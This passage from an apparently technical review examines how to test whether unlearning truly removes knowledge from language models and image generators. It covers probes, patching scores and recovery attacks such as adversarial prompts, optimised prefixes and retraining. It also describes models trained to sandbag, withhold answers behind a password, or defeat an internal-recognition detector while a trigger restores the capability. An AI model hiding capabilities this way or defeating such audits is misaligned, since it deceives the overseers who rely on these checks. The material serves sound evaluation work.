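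The proposed remedy fixes each class's weights to its average feature, so that erasure has to change the features. Combined with UNSIR, it lowered the probe's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 class to 31.2%, although the classifier itself still recognised 12.9% of the images. The probe scored far higher, 77.4%, on a network retrained without the class, so the remedy doesn't reproduce a network that never learned it. The lower score might still appeal to a developer who fears that someone will retrain the network to recover the class.

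### Reading an answer through later layers

A probe has to be trained, which can add knowledge. The logit lens avoids this by applying a language model's own output layer to the activations of an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. If the right answer gets a high probability halfway through the network, the model has the information by that layer, even if later layers suppress it.

In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) applied the same projection to a model's weights to find vectors that encode particular concepts. They found that existing erasure methods barely change these vectors and mostly suppress their effect while the model runs. When they disabled the vectors directly, the model lost the associated knowledge and became harder to attack.

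The logit lens relies on earlier layers writing information in the form that the output layer reads. An erasure method can move the activations out of that form, and the lens then misses knowledge that is still there. Lee and colleagues designed their Unlearning Depth Score to avoid such misses by patching, which here means copying activations from the erased model into the full model as the full model runs. The full model learned the forget set and can use the information. If it can still produce the right answer from the erased model's activations, the erased model has kept the information.

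In both stages of the procedure, the full model processes a question followed by its correct answer, and the researchers record the log-probability of each token in the key part of the answer, such as a name or date.

1. They replace the full model's activations at one layer with those of a reference model that never saw the forget set, at the positions where the model predicts those tokens. The average fall in log-probability, Δ_ref, shows how much the forgotten knowledge matters at that layer. They repeat this for every layer and keep those where the fall exceeds 0.05.
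2. They do the same with activations from the erased model, which gives a fall of Δ_erased at each layer.

If erasure worked, the erased model's activations should hurt the answer as much as the reference model's do. The score for one question is

UDS = Σ [Δ_ref × clip(Δ_erased/Δ_ref)] / Σ Δ_ref

where both sums run over the layers kept in the first stage and clip limits the ratio to between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means that the knowledge is intact, and 1 means that it is as absent as in the reference model. The model's overall score is the average over questions.

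In one example, a model was trained to prefer "I don't know" to make it forget that an invented author writes historical fiction. The table shows the drops at five layers and the share of the knowledge erased according to each method.

| Layer | Δ_ref | Δ_erased | Share erased, patching | Share erased, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 11% | 100% |
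| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 11% | 100% |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 23% | 100% |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 25% | 25% |

At layer 13, patching in activations from the reference model cuts the probability of a typical answer token to about 27% of its original value, while patching in those from the erased model cuts it only to about 74%. Most of the information must therefore still be in the erased model's activations, although none is visible with the logit lens. Over all the layers, the fact's erasure score is 0.80 with the logit lens and 0.21 with patching.

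### How far to trust the depth score

Lee and colleagues compared 20 metrics on 60 models trained with or without the forget set. The depth score had the highest AUC at 0.971 (a d′ of about 2.7), followed by the Truth Ratio at 0.947 and the logit lens at 0.927. With 30 models in each group, the standard error is about 0.02, so the depth score's lead over these two could be due to chance. Two other internal measures did much worse. One compares the overall geometry of two models' activations (0.648), and the other compares how sensitive their weights are to the forget set (0.712). Both can change for reasons unrelated to the forgotten facts.

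Lee and colleagues suggest 0.77, the threshold that best separated the two groups, as the cutoff for calling a model erased. A further test suggests this cutoff is lenient. They scored models that had never seen some of the 20 forgotten authors but had learned about the rest. At the smallest model size, one billion parameters, a model that had never seen a tenth of the authors scored 0.153, and one that had never seen half of them scored 0.496. If the score keeps rising in proportion to the share of authors never seen, a model could reach 0.77 while still knowing everything about four or five of the 20, which would be a complete failure for someone who had asked for one of those authors to be forgotten.

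Scores after erasure vary with the method and its settings. In the configuration that did best on other metrics, RMU scored 0.667 and NPO 0.619, so both would fail at a threshold of 0.77. NPO with a higher learning rate scored about 0.82 and would pass. Fine-tuning on "I don't know" scored 0.25, which fits the view that it mostly suppresses the capability.

The score also varies between kinds of question. One model fine-tuned on "I don't know" scored 0.076 overall, but 0.624 on yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 on every other kind. The yes-or-no score may be higher because "I don't know" partly contradicts a yes. Only 21 of the 361 questions scored were yes-or-no, so the exact figure of 0.624 is uncertain.

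Because the score is clipped, a model can get a perfect 1 either by matching the reference model or by having activations too damaged for the full model to use. The score could also give a false alarm. An erased model is made from the full model and the reference model isn't, so the full model may work better with the erased model's activations, which would make knowledge seem to remain. Tests on the 60 models can't rule this out, since none of them went through erasure. All the tests used TOFU's invented authors and short factual answers.

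The biggest practical obstacle is that the first stage needs a reference model, which developers rarely have for hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues show that the second stage alone ranks 150 erased models in almost the same order as the full score (rank correlation 0.994). An auditor without a reference model could therefore tell which of two models had lost more knowledge, but would have no scale for judging whether either had lost enough.

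### Recognition without an admission

In a concealed information test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys, such as the real murder weapon among four others. Someone who recognises the true item tends to have a stronger bodily response to it, even while denying any knowledge. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) applies this idea to a model's activations with a method called the Probe of Internal Recognition.

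The method uses multiple-choice questions and records the model's activations at the last token of each option. On questions that the model is known to answer correctly, it subtracts the average activation for the wrong options from the activation for the right one, then averages the differences:

w = average over known questions of (x_right − mean of x_wrong)

On a new question, the readout scores each option by projecting that option's activation onto w, and takes the highest-scoring option as the one the model recognises. This is a forced choice based on the model's internal activations, so a general reluctance to answer shouldn't affect it. The wrong options serve as controls, so the readout needs no reference model.

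Dingeto compared recognition of concealed answers with an "unknown-item" level, the readout's accuracy on questions the model doesn't know. This level is usually a little above the 25% expected by chance. That may be because the options contain clues, or because the unknown group includes questions the model half knows, since a question counts as unknown unless the model answers it correctly in every order of the options. Across eight models told to answer deceptively, recognition was 70% to 87%, and the unknown-item level was 28% to 40%.

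The next table covers models changed by further training. A password-locked model answers properly only when the prompt contains a password, and a circuit-broken model's activations depart from their normal pattern when it deals with a dangerous topic.

| Model | Recognition before | Recognition after | Unknown-item level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, trained to withhold | – | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2, trained to imitate a weaker model | – | 0.63 | 0.34 |
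| Gemma 2, password-locked | – | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma 2, circuit-broken | – | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma 2, erased with RMU | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 2.5, erased with RMU | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 2.5, erased with NPO | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Zephyr, erased with RMU | 0.91 | 0.46 | – |
| Zephyr, erased with NPO | 0.91 | 0.51 | – |

In three of the four models that withhold answers, recognition stays between 0.85 and 0.93. The fourth, which imitates a weaker model, scores 0.63. Such imitation may be closer to how a capable model would hide its knowledge. After RMU, recognition in Gemma falls from 0.85 to 0.39, near the unknown-item level of 0.35. Dingeto interprets this contrast as the difference between withholding an answer and being unable to give one.

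That interpretation depends on what "can't" means. Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, even if further training may restore some of it. By the definition used here, that knowledge may still be only suppressed. RMU scrambles activations, so it may destroy the form of the information that the readout uses while leaving enough elsewhere for retraining to recover the knowledge. The readout would then fail to detect it, much as the logit lens failed to detect the historical novelist. The fall in recognition shows that RMU reaches deeper than a password lock, but not that the knowledge is gone.

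The data are also limited. The 95% interval for Gemma's 0.39 runs from 0.30 to 0.49, so some recognition could remain, and NPO produced only a partial drop in Zephyr. In a run that erased only cybersecurity, recognition fell to 0.34 on that topic, but also from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry. Dingeto correctly describes biology and chemistry as still readable, but the method clearly disturbed them.

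Dingeto partly answers the objection that a probe may find information the model never uses. Adding the direction w to Gemma's activations for a wrong option made the model choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The model is therefore sensitive to w, although adding it usually didn't change the model's choice.

Verdicts on single questions are much less reliable than the averages. One internal detector flags a question when the recognised option scores well above the one the model chose. In the model trained to withhold, it separated hidden answers from unknown ones with an AUC of 0.718 (a d′ of about 0.8), compared with 0.645 for a detector that used only the model's outward behaviour. The internal detector also did better on the password-locked model (0.892 against 0.845), but slightly worse on the circuit-broken one (0.848 against 0.860). Combining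 internal and behavioural evidence gave the best results on both of those models.

The readout requires a set of candidate answers, so it can't be used to test for many of the capabilities that developers most want to remove, such as planning a long laboratory procedure. For short factual questions without answer options, Dingeto sampled candidates from the model's own answers. In a model trained to withhold answers, the readout then picked the right candidate 74% of the time, but a control that used only the candidates' text did so 68% of the time.

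A model can also learn to defeat the readout. Dingeto trained one to withhold its answers while shrinking the difference between right and wrong options along w. Recognition fell to the level of unknown items, even when w was refitted to the new model, but a trigger phrase still brought out the capability. An erasure method that used this readout as a training target could produce the same result unintentionally. The readout would then be at chance because the network had learned to defeat it, as with Elazar and Goldberg's adversary.

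## Trying to recover the capability

When a model's answers and activations show no trace of a capability, an auditor can still try to recover it by searching for an unusual prompt, steering the model while it generates, or training it further. If the model regains the capability with very little help, the erasure probably only suppressed it. However, the attempt can also give the model a capability it no longer had, which causes a false alarm.

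### The control that many attempts lack

In the earlier example of spectrum bias, suppression cut d′ from 2.33 to 0.33, so the audit caught only about 20% of the suppressed models while flagging 12% of the clean ones. Suppose a recovery attempt raises the suppressed models' scores by 1.5 standard deviations and the clean models' by 0.2. At the same threshold, the audit now catches 75% of the suppressed models and flags 17% of the clean ones, and d′ rises from 0.33 to 1.63.

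If the attempt instead teaches the knowledge to every model, it might raise both groups' scores by 1.5. The auditor still catches 75% of the suppressed models, but also flags 63% of the clean ones. The d′ is still 0.33, so the auditor could have got the same result by lowering the threshold.

An auditor who runs the attempt only on erased models sees a success rate of 75% in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the auditor has to run the same attempt on a reference model, with the same data, budget and judge. Many recovery studies leave out this control, but Dorna et al. and Kaleem both included it when they retrained erased models on forgotten facts.

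### The best of many tries

Auditors usually make many attempts to recover a capability, because real attackers do. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of falsely succeeding on a clean model, through a lucky guess or a judging error. If the auditor makes 50 independent attempts and reports the best, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 2%, the rate for each attempt would have to be about 0.04%.

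Repeated attempts do help to find real knowledge. If each attempt succeeds on a suppressed model 10% of the time, 50 attempts produce at least one success 99.5% of the time, and d′ rises from 0.8 for a single attempt to 2.2 for 50 attempts where any success counts. An auditor can do better by requiring at least three successes, which still catches 89% of the suppressed models, flags only 8% of the clean ones, and raises d′ to 2.6.

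Every choice the auditor makes after seeing results also counts as a try, including the wording of a prompt, the random seed and the learning rate. If a study reports only its best setting, readers can't tell how many tries it took. In a fair control, the auditor gives the reference model the same number of tries.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Retraining a network on erased material can bring it back even if it was gone, as in Kodama and colleagues' experiment. To avoid this problem, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, erased a set of unrelated facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. Learning when one event happened shouldn't help a model date another, but retraining on some of the facts may uncover the rest if erasure hid them all in the same way.

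Under their strict definition of removal, information about a question is gone only if the erased model's weights would have been the same, apart from chance, had the right answer been different. In information theory terms, the weights and the answer then have zero mutual information. The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949.

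The experiments used four sets of questions: the years of twentieth-century events, general knowledge from MMLU, a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and random birth years for invented people. The researchers tried three erasure methods, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3: a form of gradient ascent, training on wrong answers, and RMU. For each set of questions, they then retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157. When erasure had done little damage to other abilities, every erased model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

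The 88% somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because the ratio includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 65% and an erased one 57%, the ratio is 88%, but guessing among four options would score 25%, and the erased model has only 80% of the original's advantage over that. A model that knew nothing would still have a ratio of 38% by guessing. Deeb and Roger also tried several learning rates and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the test facts. With 157 questions, that could add a few points, far too few to explain the result.

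The invented birthdays provide the cleanest evidence because one invented person's birth year is unrelated to another's. With the real facts, retraining might also teach a model how to handle the question format, which would help even a model that never knew the facts. Retraining a model that had never seen them would have shown the size of this effect, but such a model is hard to produce for twentieth-century history.

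Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retained questions fell to 25%, the level of guessing. Retraining still restored high accuracy on the forgotten facts, so much of the information had remained in the model's weights even though the erasure had ruined its visible abilities.

### Attempts that add information

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* argues that many recovery attempts teach the model new information while testing what it knows. Its clearest evidence comes from Phi-1.5, a small language model that could not have known about TOFU's invented authors because it was released before TOFU existed. The researchers trained it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about these authors, and its accuracy on other questions from the set rose significantly. An auditor who saw the same rise in a model whose knowledge had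 been erased might have called it recovered knowledge.

The paper attributes the rise to spurious correlations in the benchmark. These could be regularities in the wording of right and wrong options, or overlap between questions about the same author, since the set has ten questions per author. Either way, the experiment provides the missing control and shows that this kind of retraining produces false alarms.

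The paper also examines computer-optimised prompts. In earlier work by Łucki and colleagues, one such prefix of 100 tokens, tuned on fewer than ten questions, raised an erased model's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions to nearly 55%. Answering 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions requires roughly 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. A hundred tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits, so the prefix could in principle contain the answers. Because guessing already gives 25%, the true requirement is only about 380 bits.

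This calculation shows only how much information the prefix could hold. The search that produced the prefix had the answers to ten questions, which amount to 20 bits, and could get information about the other 1,290 answers only through the models it used. A prefix tuned in this way is unlikely to contain the answers to questions it was never tuned on.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained a copy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the WMDP biosecurity questions until it had memorised them, then used seven of the questions to optimise a prefix on that copy. Adding the prefix to the questions raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. This model had never gone through erasure, so the prefix had no suppression to undo. The paper concludes that the prefix injected knowledge, but the prefix may instead have helped a small model use what it already knew, or corrected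 a preference for certain answer letters. Under any of these explanations, a 14-point gain in an erased model would not by itself be evidence of suppression.

The critique is weaker against recovery attempts that supply very little information. In one result the same paper cites, a model scored 64.4% on the biosecurity questions before RMU erasure, 29.9% after it, and 62.4% after further training on just five samples from the retained data. Five samples of permitted text can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions. Learning the format might help a model that lacks the knowledge to pick up clues, but even always choosing the longest option scores only 42%.

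A failed attempt to recover the capability can also be misleading. The paper found that retraining usually needed fewer samples when its data had the same format as the data used for erasure, such as multiple-choice questions. An auditor who doesn't know how the developer erased the knowledge may therefore choose the wrong format and miss knowledge the model still has.

### Counting leaks without a reference model

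In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tried to recover facts about two of the fictional authors in TOFU from a three-billion-parameter Llama model. They used 40 questions in eight styles of prompt, including role play, appeals to authority and text for the model to complete. A second language model reworded the failed prompts for another attempt. A third scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and the researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a success.

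The average attack success rate was 87.5% for the original model, 72.8% after NPO, 74.7% and 75.3% after two variants of NPO, and 84.3% after RMU. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the erased facts remain highly recoverable, although the same models had looked much like a reference model in TOFU's usual statistical comparison.

That comparison requires a reference model, but the study gives no attack success rate for it, and the missing figure could change the conclusion. If F is the reference model's success rate and the original model's 87.5% is the hit rate, the correction used earlier for image classifiers gives (0.728 − F)/(0.875 − F) as the share of facts still present after NPO. That share is 78% if F is 20%, but only 16% if F is 70%.

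Several details suggest that F could be high. Failed attempts were retried, and the judge sometimes accepted invented answers. For example, one erased model's reply listed an author's parents as an architect and a journalist. The correct answer was a florist and a game developer, but the judge scored the reply 0.739. Some of the facts are also easy to guess. The study's main example of recovery is that the writer Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model could guess from the name.

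Other replies are hard to explain without residual knowledge. One model produced the correct statement that the same writer had won the Prix Goncourt, and the NPO model reproduced a long sentence about another author's parents almost word for word. At least some of the facts survived, but the success rates don't show how many.

The threshold matters most for RMU, which had the highest success rate. A person checked ten replies and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. The three RMU replies among them scored 0.189, 0.213 and 0.214, all close to the threshold of 0.2. Two described a novelist as an expert on computer programming, and the third mostly elaborated on information already in the question. Three replies are too few to be sure, but a slightly stricter threshold might have moved RMU from the worst method to the best.

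The elaborate prompts may also have contributed less than the headline figures suggest. Prompts that asked the question almost directly succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, about as often as the average prompt. Either the erasure fails even on nearly plain questions, or the retries and a lenient judge produce rates this high for almost any prompt. Running the direct questions on the reference model would show which explanation is right.

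### Resistance and collapse

Recovery can also fail because the erased model is too damaged to recover anything. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) used 12 methods to erase hazardous knowledge from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They then retrained 11 of the resulting models on 50 documents from the forget set for at most 500 steps and measured the change in accuracy on WMDP.

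To interpret the results, they used CoFi, which estimates how much each weight matters for predicting a set of texts. It squares the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to each weight and averages the result over the texts. Comparing the values before and after erasure shows whether the method mainly changed how the model handles the forbidden topic or changed how it handles everything.

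| Erasure methods | Change on forget-set texts | Change on ordinary text | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | Under 0.1% | 0.2% to 0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1% to 7.6% | 0.2% to 2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 2.8% to 14.2% | 11.4% to 15.3% | 0 to 1.2 points |

The first and third groups both regained almost no accuracy, for opposite reasons. The methods in the first group had barely changed the model, so it had nothing to regain. Those in the third group had reduced it to guessing on the hazardous questions and badly damaged its general abilities. Someone who looked only at the accuracy regained might have called all six methods robust.

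The gain therefore has to be compared with the loss. Gradient ascent cut accuracy on the hazardous questions by 55%, down to the level of guessing, which implies that the original model scored about 56%. RMU cut accuracy by 48%, or about 27 points, and retraining returned 27.4 points. Adaptive-RMU cut it by about 30 points, and retraining returned 30.2. On these estimates, retraining restored essentially all the lost accuracy in both models.

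Ataee and Triantafillou had no model that had never learned the hazardous material, so they can't say how much the 50 documents would have taught one. The models in the first group, which still had their knowledge, gained nothing from the documents, so the training doesn't seem to raise test scores in general. This is only a partial answer, because a model without that knowledge would have had more to learn and might have gained more.

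The collapsed models may still hold the knowledge too. The ruined RMU model in Deeb and Roger's experiment regained its forgotten facts after more extensive retraining, with a learning rate tuned for it. To check whether the retraining was sufficient, an auditor could give a collapsed model the same amount of retraining on a permitted topic that it has also lost. If the permitted knowledge doesn't return either, the failure to recover the forbidden knowledge is not evidence that it is gone.

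Repairing a collapsed model can create the opposite error, in which a general improvement is mistaken for the return of a hidden capability. In a small 2026 experiment on erased versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuning on school mathematics problems raised one model's WMDP biosecurity score from 26.4% to 54.1%. Its MMLU score also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%, so the model had become better at answering questions in general. An RMU-erased model gave much stronger evidence of suppression. Fine-tuning on the same problems raised its biosecurity score from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original model's 73.2%, while its MMLU score fell by three points.

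The experiment also compared the models' chosen options with what they wrote. For two RMU-type models, removing a direction in the activations that distinguished the erased model from the original raised their scores to 54% and 58%. In a sample of the newly correct answers, only 40% and 47% came with reasoning that supported them. In the rest, the text contradicted the chosen option, failed to support it or made no sense.

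These low shares don't mean that more than half of the recovery was false. Among answers the same models got right both before and after the change, only 63% and 60% had sound reasoning, so erasure had damaged the models' writing in general. Some correct choices must also be luck. If a model that scores 54% on four-option questions knows some answers and guesses the rest, about 29% of its correct answers are lucky guesses. Reading the text that accompanies an answer is a useful check, but the results need to be compared with a baseline.

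### Looking for an erased image

Image generators give an auditor more ways to attempt recovery, because the auditor can supply pictures as well as words. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tested seven erasure methods on ten kinds of object and three artistic styles. The paper distinguishes methods that steer the model away from a concept from those that destroy its ability to draw it, which is close to the distinction between suppression and removal.

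The recovery attempts fall into three families. The first searches for an input, either an adversarial prompt or one made by textual inversion, which fits the numerical code for a new word to example images. The second gives the model part of a picture. In inpainting, the model fills a gap in an image of the concept. In completion, the original model carries out the first 5 or 10 of 50 drawing steps and the erased model does the rest. The third adds extra random noise while the model draws. A fourth kind of test doesn't attempt recovery, but tracks what the model draws in place of the concept as erasure gets stronger.

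The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on other concepts, as a measure of damage.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Textual inversion | Adversarial prompt | Extra noise | Completion from step 5 | Completion from step 10 | Inpainting | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 69.1% | 75.0% |
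| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 30.7% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 69.1% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 13.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 68.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 27.7% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 68.5% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 66.8% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 63.8% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 61.7% | 52.2% |

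An attempt to recover a concept can supply the concept itself, as inpainting does. The classifier judged the whole image, most of which was a real picture of the concept, so even the models that resisted every other attempt scored above 60%. A model that had never seen a church would probably also score well if asked to fill in a patch of a church wall. Lu and colleagues also compared only the filled area with the concept's name, which is more informative. The original model scored 29.5 on this measure, and the erased models scored between 22.7 and 26.9.

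Completion has a milder form of the same problem. After ten steps the original model has drawn the rough shapes, and a model that has no knowledge of churches might still turn a tall outline with a spire into an image that a classifier labels a church. The rise from 3.2% at step 5 to 21.2% at step 10 for STEREO could reflect residual knowledge or just the larger hint.

Textual inversion was the most effective attempt overall, but its inventors designed it to teach generators new subjects, such as a particular toy. A word fitted to pictures of churches can describe a church using other things the model can draw, so UCE's 71.2% doesn't prove that the original concept survived. The low rates for gradient ascent, the task vector and STEREO show that the procedure doesn't work on every model, but those three models are also the worst at drawing other concepts. The procedure may have failed on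 them because they had lost the concept, or because they had lost some of the general ability that textual inversion relies on.

Adding noise is an attractive test because it supplies no information about the concept. But Lu and colleagues ran the test several times at different noise levels and kept the image that best matched the concept's name. For UCE, an ordinary sampler with the standard amount of noise already produced the concept 18.3% of the time, and their procedure raised this only to 21.9%. Choosing the best of several images could easily account for the difference. For ESD-u the rise was larger, from 13.8% to 27.7%, but we can't tell how much of it is due to the extra noise without applying the same selection to images from the ordinary sampler.

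A true reference model is rarely available because nobody retrains a large image generator just to leave out one concept, such as churches. An auditor could approximate one by making the same recovery attempt on a comparable subject that the generator is known never to have seen. If textual inversion produces the unfamiliar subject 60% of the time, a 65% success rate on an erased concept is weak evidence that any of the concept remained.

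### Fine-tuning an image generator

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tried to reverse UCE and ESD with brief further training and found that erased concepts often returned in convincing detail. One of their two methods uses DreamBooth, a technique for teaching a generator a new subject from a few pictures. They trained the erased models on images of the erased concept, so the training could have created the capability rather than recovered it.

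Their other method reverses ESD. It trains the erased model to exaggerate the difference between a model's predictions with and without the concept's name. If those predictions come from the erased model, the method amplifies something that was still there, which would be strong evidence of suppression. If they come from the original model, the method copies the concept back in. The paper's notation doesn't make clear which model supplies the predictions, so the evidence is hard to weigh.

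Fine-tuning a model on the erased concept could reteach it, so Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, fine-tuned erased models on something unrelated. They erased the concept "gun", then used four pictures of a dog to teach each model that particular dog, as an ordinary user might. In models erased with ESD, the attack success rate for guns rose from 0.02 to 0.24 after fine-tuning with DreamBooth, and to 0.06 and 0.10 after two other kinds of fine-tuning. Pictures of a dog can't teach a model to draw guns, so the ability must have survived the erasure.

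The size of the effect depends on the erasure method. All the basic success rates in the comparison are multiples of 0.02, which suggests 50 trials per model. If so, ESD went from one success to twelve, which is very unlikely to be chance. UCE went from four to five after DreamBooth, which could easily be chance. The method Li and colleagues propose, which leaves the most stable parts of the network untouched during erasure, went from zero successes to three.

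After DreamBooth fine-tuning, one search for adversarial prompts succeeded against ESD 51% of the time, up from 20%, while another's success rate fell from 47% to 24%. Fine-tuning had apparently weakened the erasure and also changed which prompts worked. Retraining on other concepts had a similarly unspecific effect in Kodama and colleagues' small networks.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that no existing method, including theirs, can guarantee protection against someone who retrains a model on the erased concept itself. Even true removal wouldn't provide that protection, because a capable generator never trained on images of guns could still learn to draw one from pictures. Resisting this kind of retraining is therefore a separate goal from erasure and is harder to achieve.

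### A test on models that certainly have the capability

*PROBE* (Xie, Zhang and Liu, 2026) extends textual inversion to video generators. PROBE is a recovery attempt, not a classifier of internal activations as its name might suggest. It keeps the model's weights fixed and fits the codes for a few new words to videos of the erased concept that the researchers generated with the original model. They used 100 videos for nudity, 20 for each kind of object and 30 for each celebrity.

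The researchers argue that anything recovered must come from information already in the weights, because the weights don't change. But they fitted the new words to videos of the concept, so the words can carry information too. Some results suggest that they do. In one erased model, the number of exposed buttocks that NudeNet detected rose from 449 to 925, compared with 650 for the original model. A count above the original's can't measure how much of the capability remained. Running the fitted words on the original model would show how far they raise the count by themselves.

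Two of the study's three erasure methods, NegPrompt and SAFREE, provide a different and valuable kind of control. They only steer the model while it generates and leave its weights unchanged, so the capability is certainly still there and any failure to recover it is a miss. The table shows how often the concept appeared before and after PROBE, and what share of the gap to the original model PROBE closed.

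| Method | Objects, CogVideoX-2B | Nudity, CogVideoX-2B | Nudity, Wan2.2-5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.2% | 56.1% | 67.3% |
| NegPrompt (weights unchanged) | 25.0% to 35.0% (32% of gap) | 42.8% to 56.2% (all) | 56.1% to 65.3% (82%) |
| SAFREE (weights unchanged) | 14.5% to 19.5% (12%) | 35.2% to 56.2% (all) | 45.8% to 51.7% (28%) |
| T2VUnlearning (weights changed) | 7.4% to 10.3% (6%) | 19.6% to 28.9% (25%) | 18.6% to 31.3% (26%) |

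For objects, PROBE failed to recover most of a capability that was fully present. With SAFREE, the tench appeared in 0.3% of cases both before and after PROBE, compared with 36% for the original model. The small recovery after T2VUnlearning is therefore poor evidence that it removed the objects. The nudity results on CogVideoX-2B are better evidence of removal, since PROBE completely reversed the other two methods there. On Wan2.2-5B, however, PROBE closed about as much of the gap for T2VUnlearning as for SAFREE, which had removed nothing.

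Xie and colleagues state that a failed attempt to recover a capability does not prove that it was removed. Yet they suggest that PROBE could not restore Donald Trump's face in a larger model, CogVideoX-5B, because the face had been almost completely removed. The tench case shows that an attempt can fail just as completely when the capability is intact.

Human ratings also cast doubt on some of the successes. After PROBE was applied to CogVideoX-5B with NegPrompt, the nudity rate measured by NudeNet rose from 47.1% to 61.8%, but people rated the videos slightly lower than before. On Wan2.2-5B with SAFREE, both NudeNet and the human ratings showed an increase in nudity.

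### What a success or a failure is worth

The value of a recovery attempt depends on how often it succeeds on models that have the capability and on models that don't. The table sorts the main kinds of attempt by what they supply.

| Attempt | What it supplies | Could it succeed on a clean model? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording a question | Pressure or a different format | Through guesses, retries or a lenient judge |
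| Optimised prefix | Tokens tuned on a few questions | Yes, for modest gains |
| Retraining on independent facts | The topic and the question format | Slightly, if the facts really are independent |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated data | Nothing about the capability | Only if it repairs general damage or misleads the judge |
| Retraining on the erased material | The capability itself | Yes |
| Textual inversion and PROBE | A description learned from examples | Yes |
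| Inpainting and completion | Part of the image | Yes |
| Extra noise | More varied images | Through repeated tries |

Suppose again that 80% of erased models retain the capability. Fine-tuning on unrelated data might succeed on 40% of models that retain it and on 2% of clean ones. A success raises the probability that the capability remains from 80% to 99%, but a failure lowers it only to 71%. Retraining on the erased material might succeed within a fixed budget on 95% of models that retain the capability and on 60% of clean ones. A success then raises the probability only to 86%, while a failure lowers it to 33%.

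Recovering a capability is the strongest evidence that it was hidden when the attempt teaches the model none of the knowledge being tested. Failure is better evidence of removal when the attempt teaches a great deal of it. An auditor can therefore start with unrelated fine-tuning or independent facts, and move to direct retraining if they find nothing. If direct retraining also fails, that is evidence of removal only if the model can still learn comparable material in the same way, since a collapsed model would fail too. Even then, a one-in-three chance that the capability remains would be too high for knowledge useful in making weapons.
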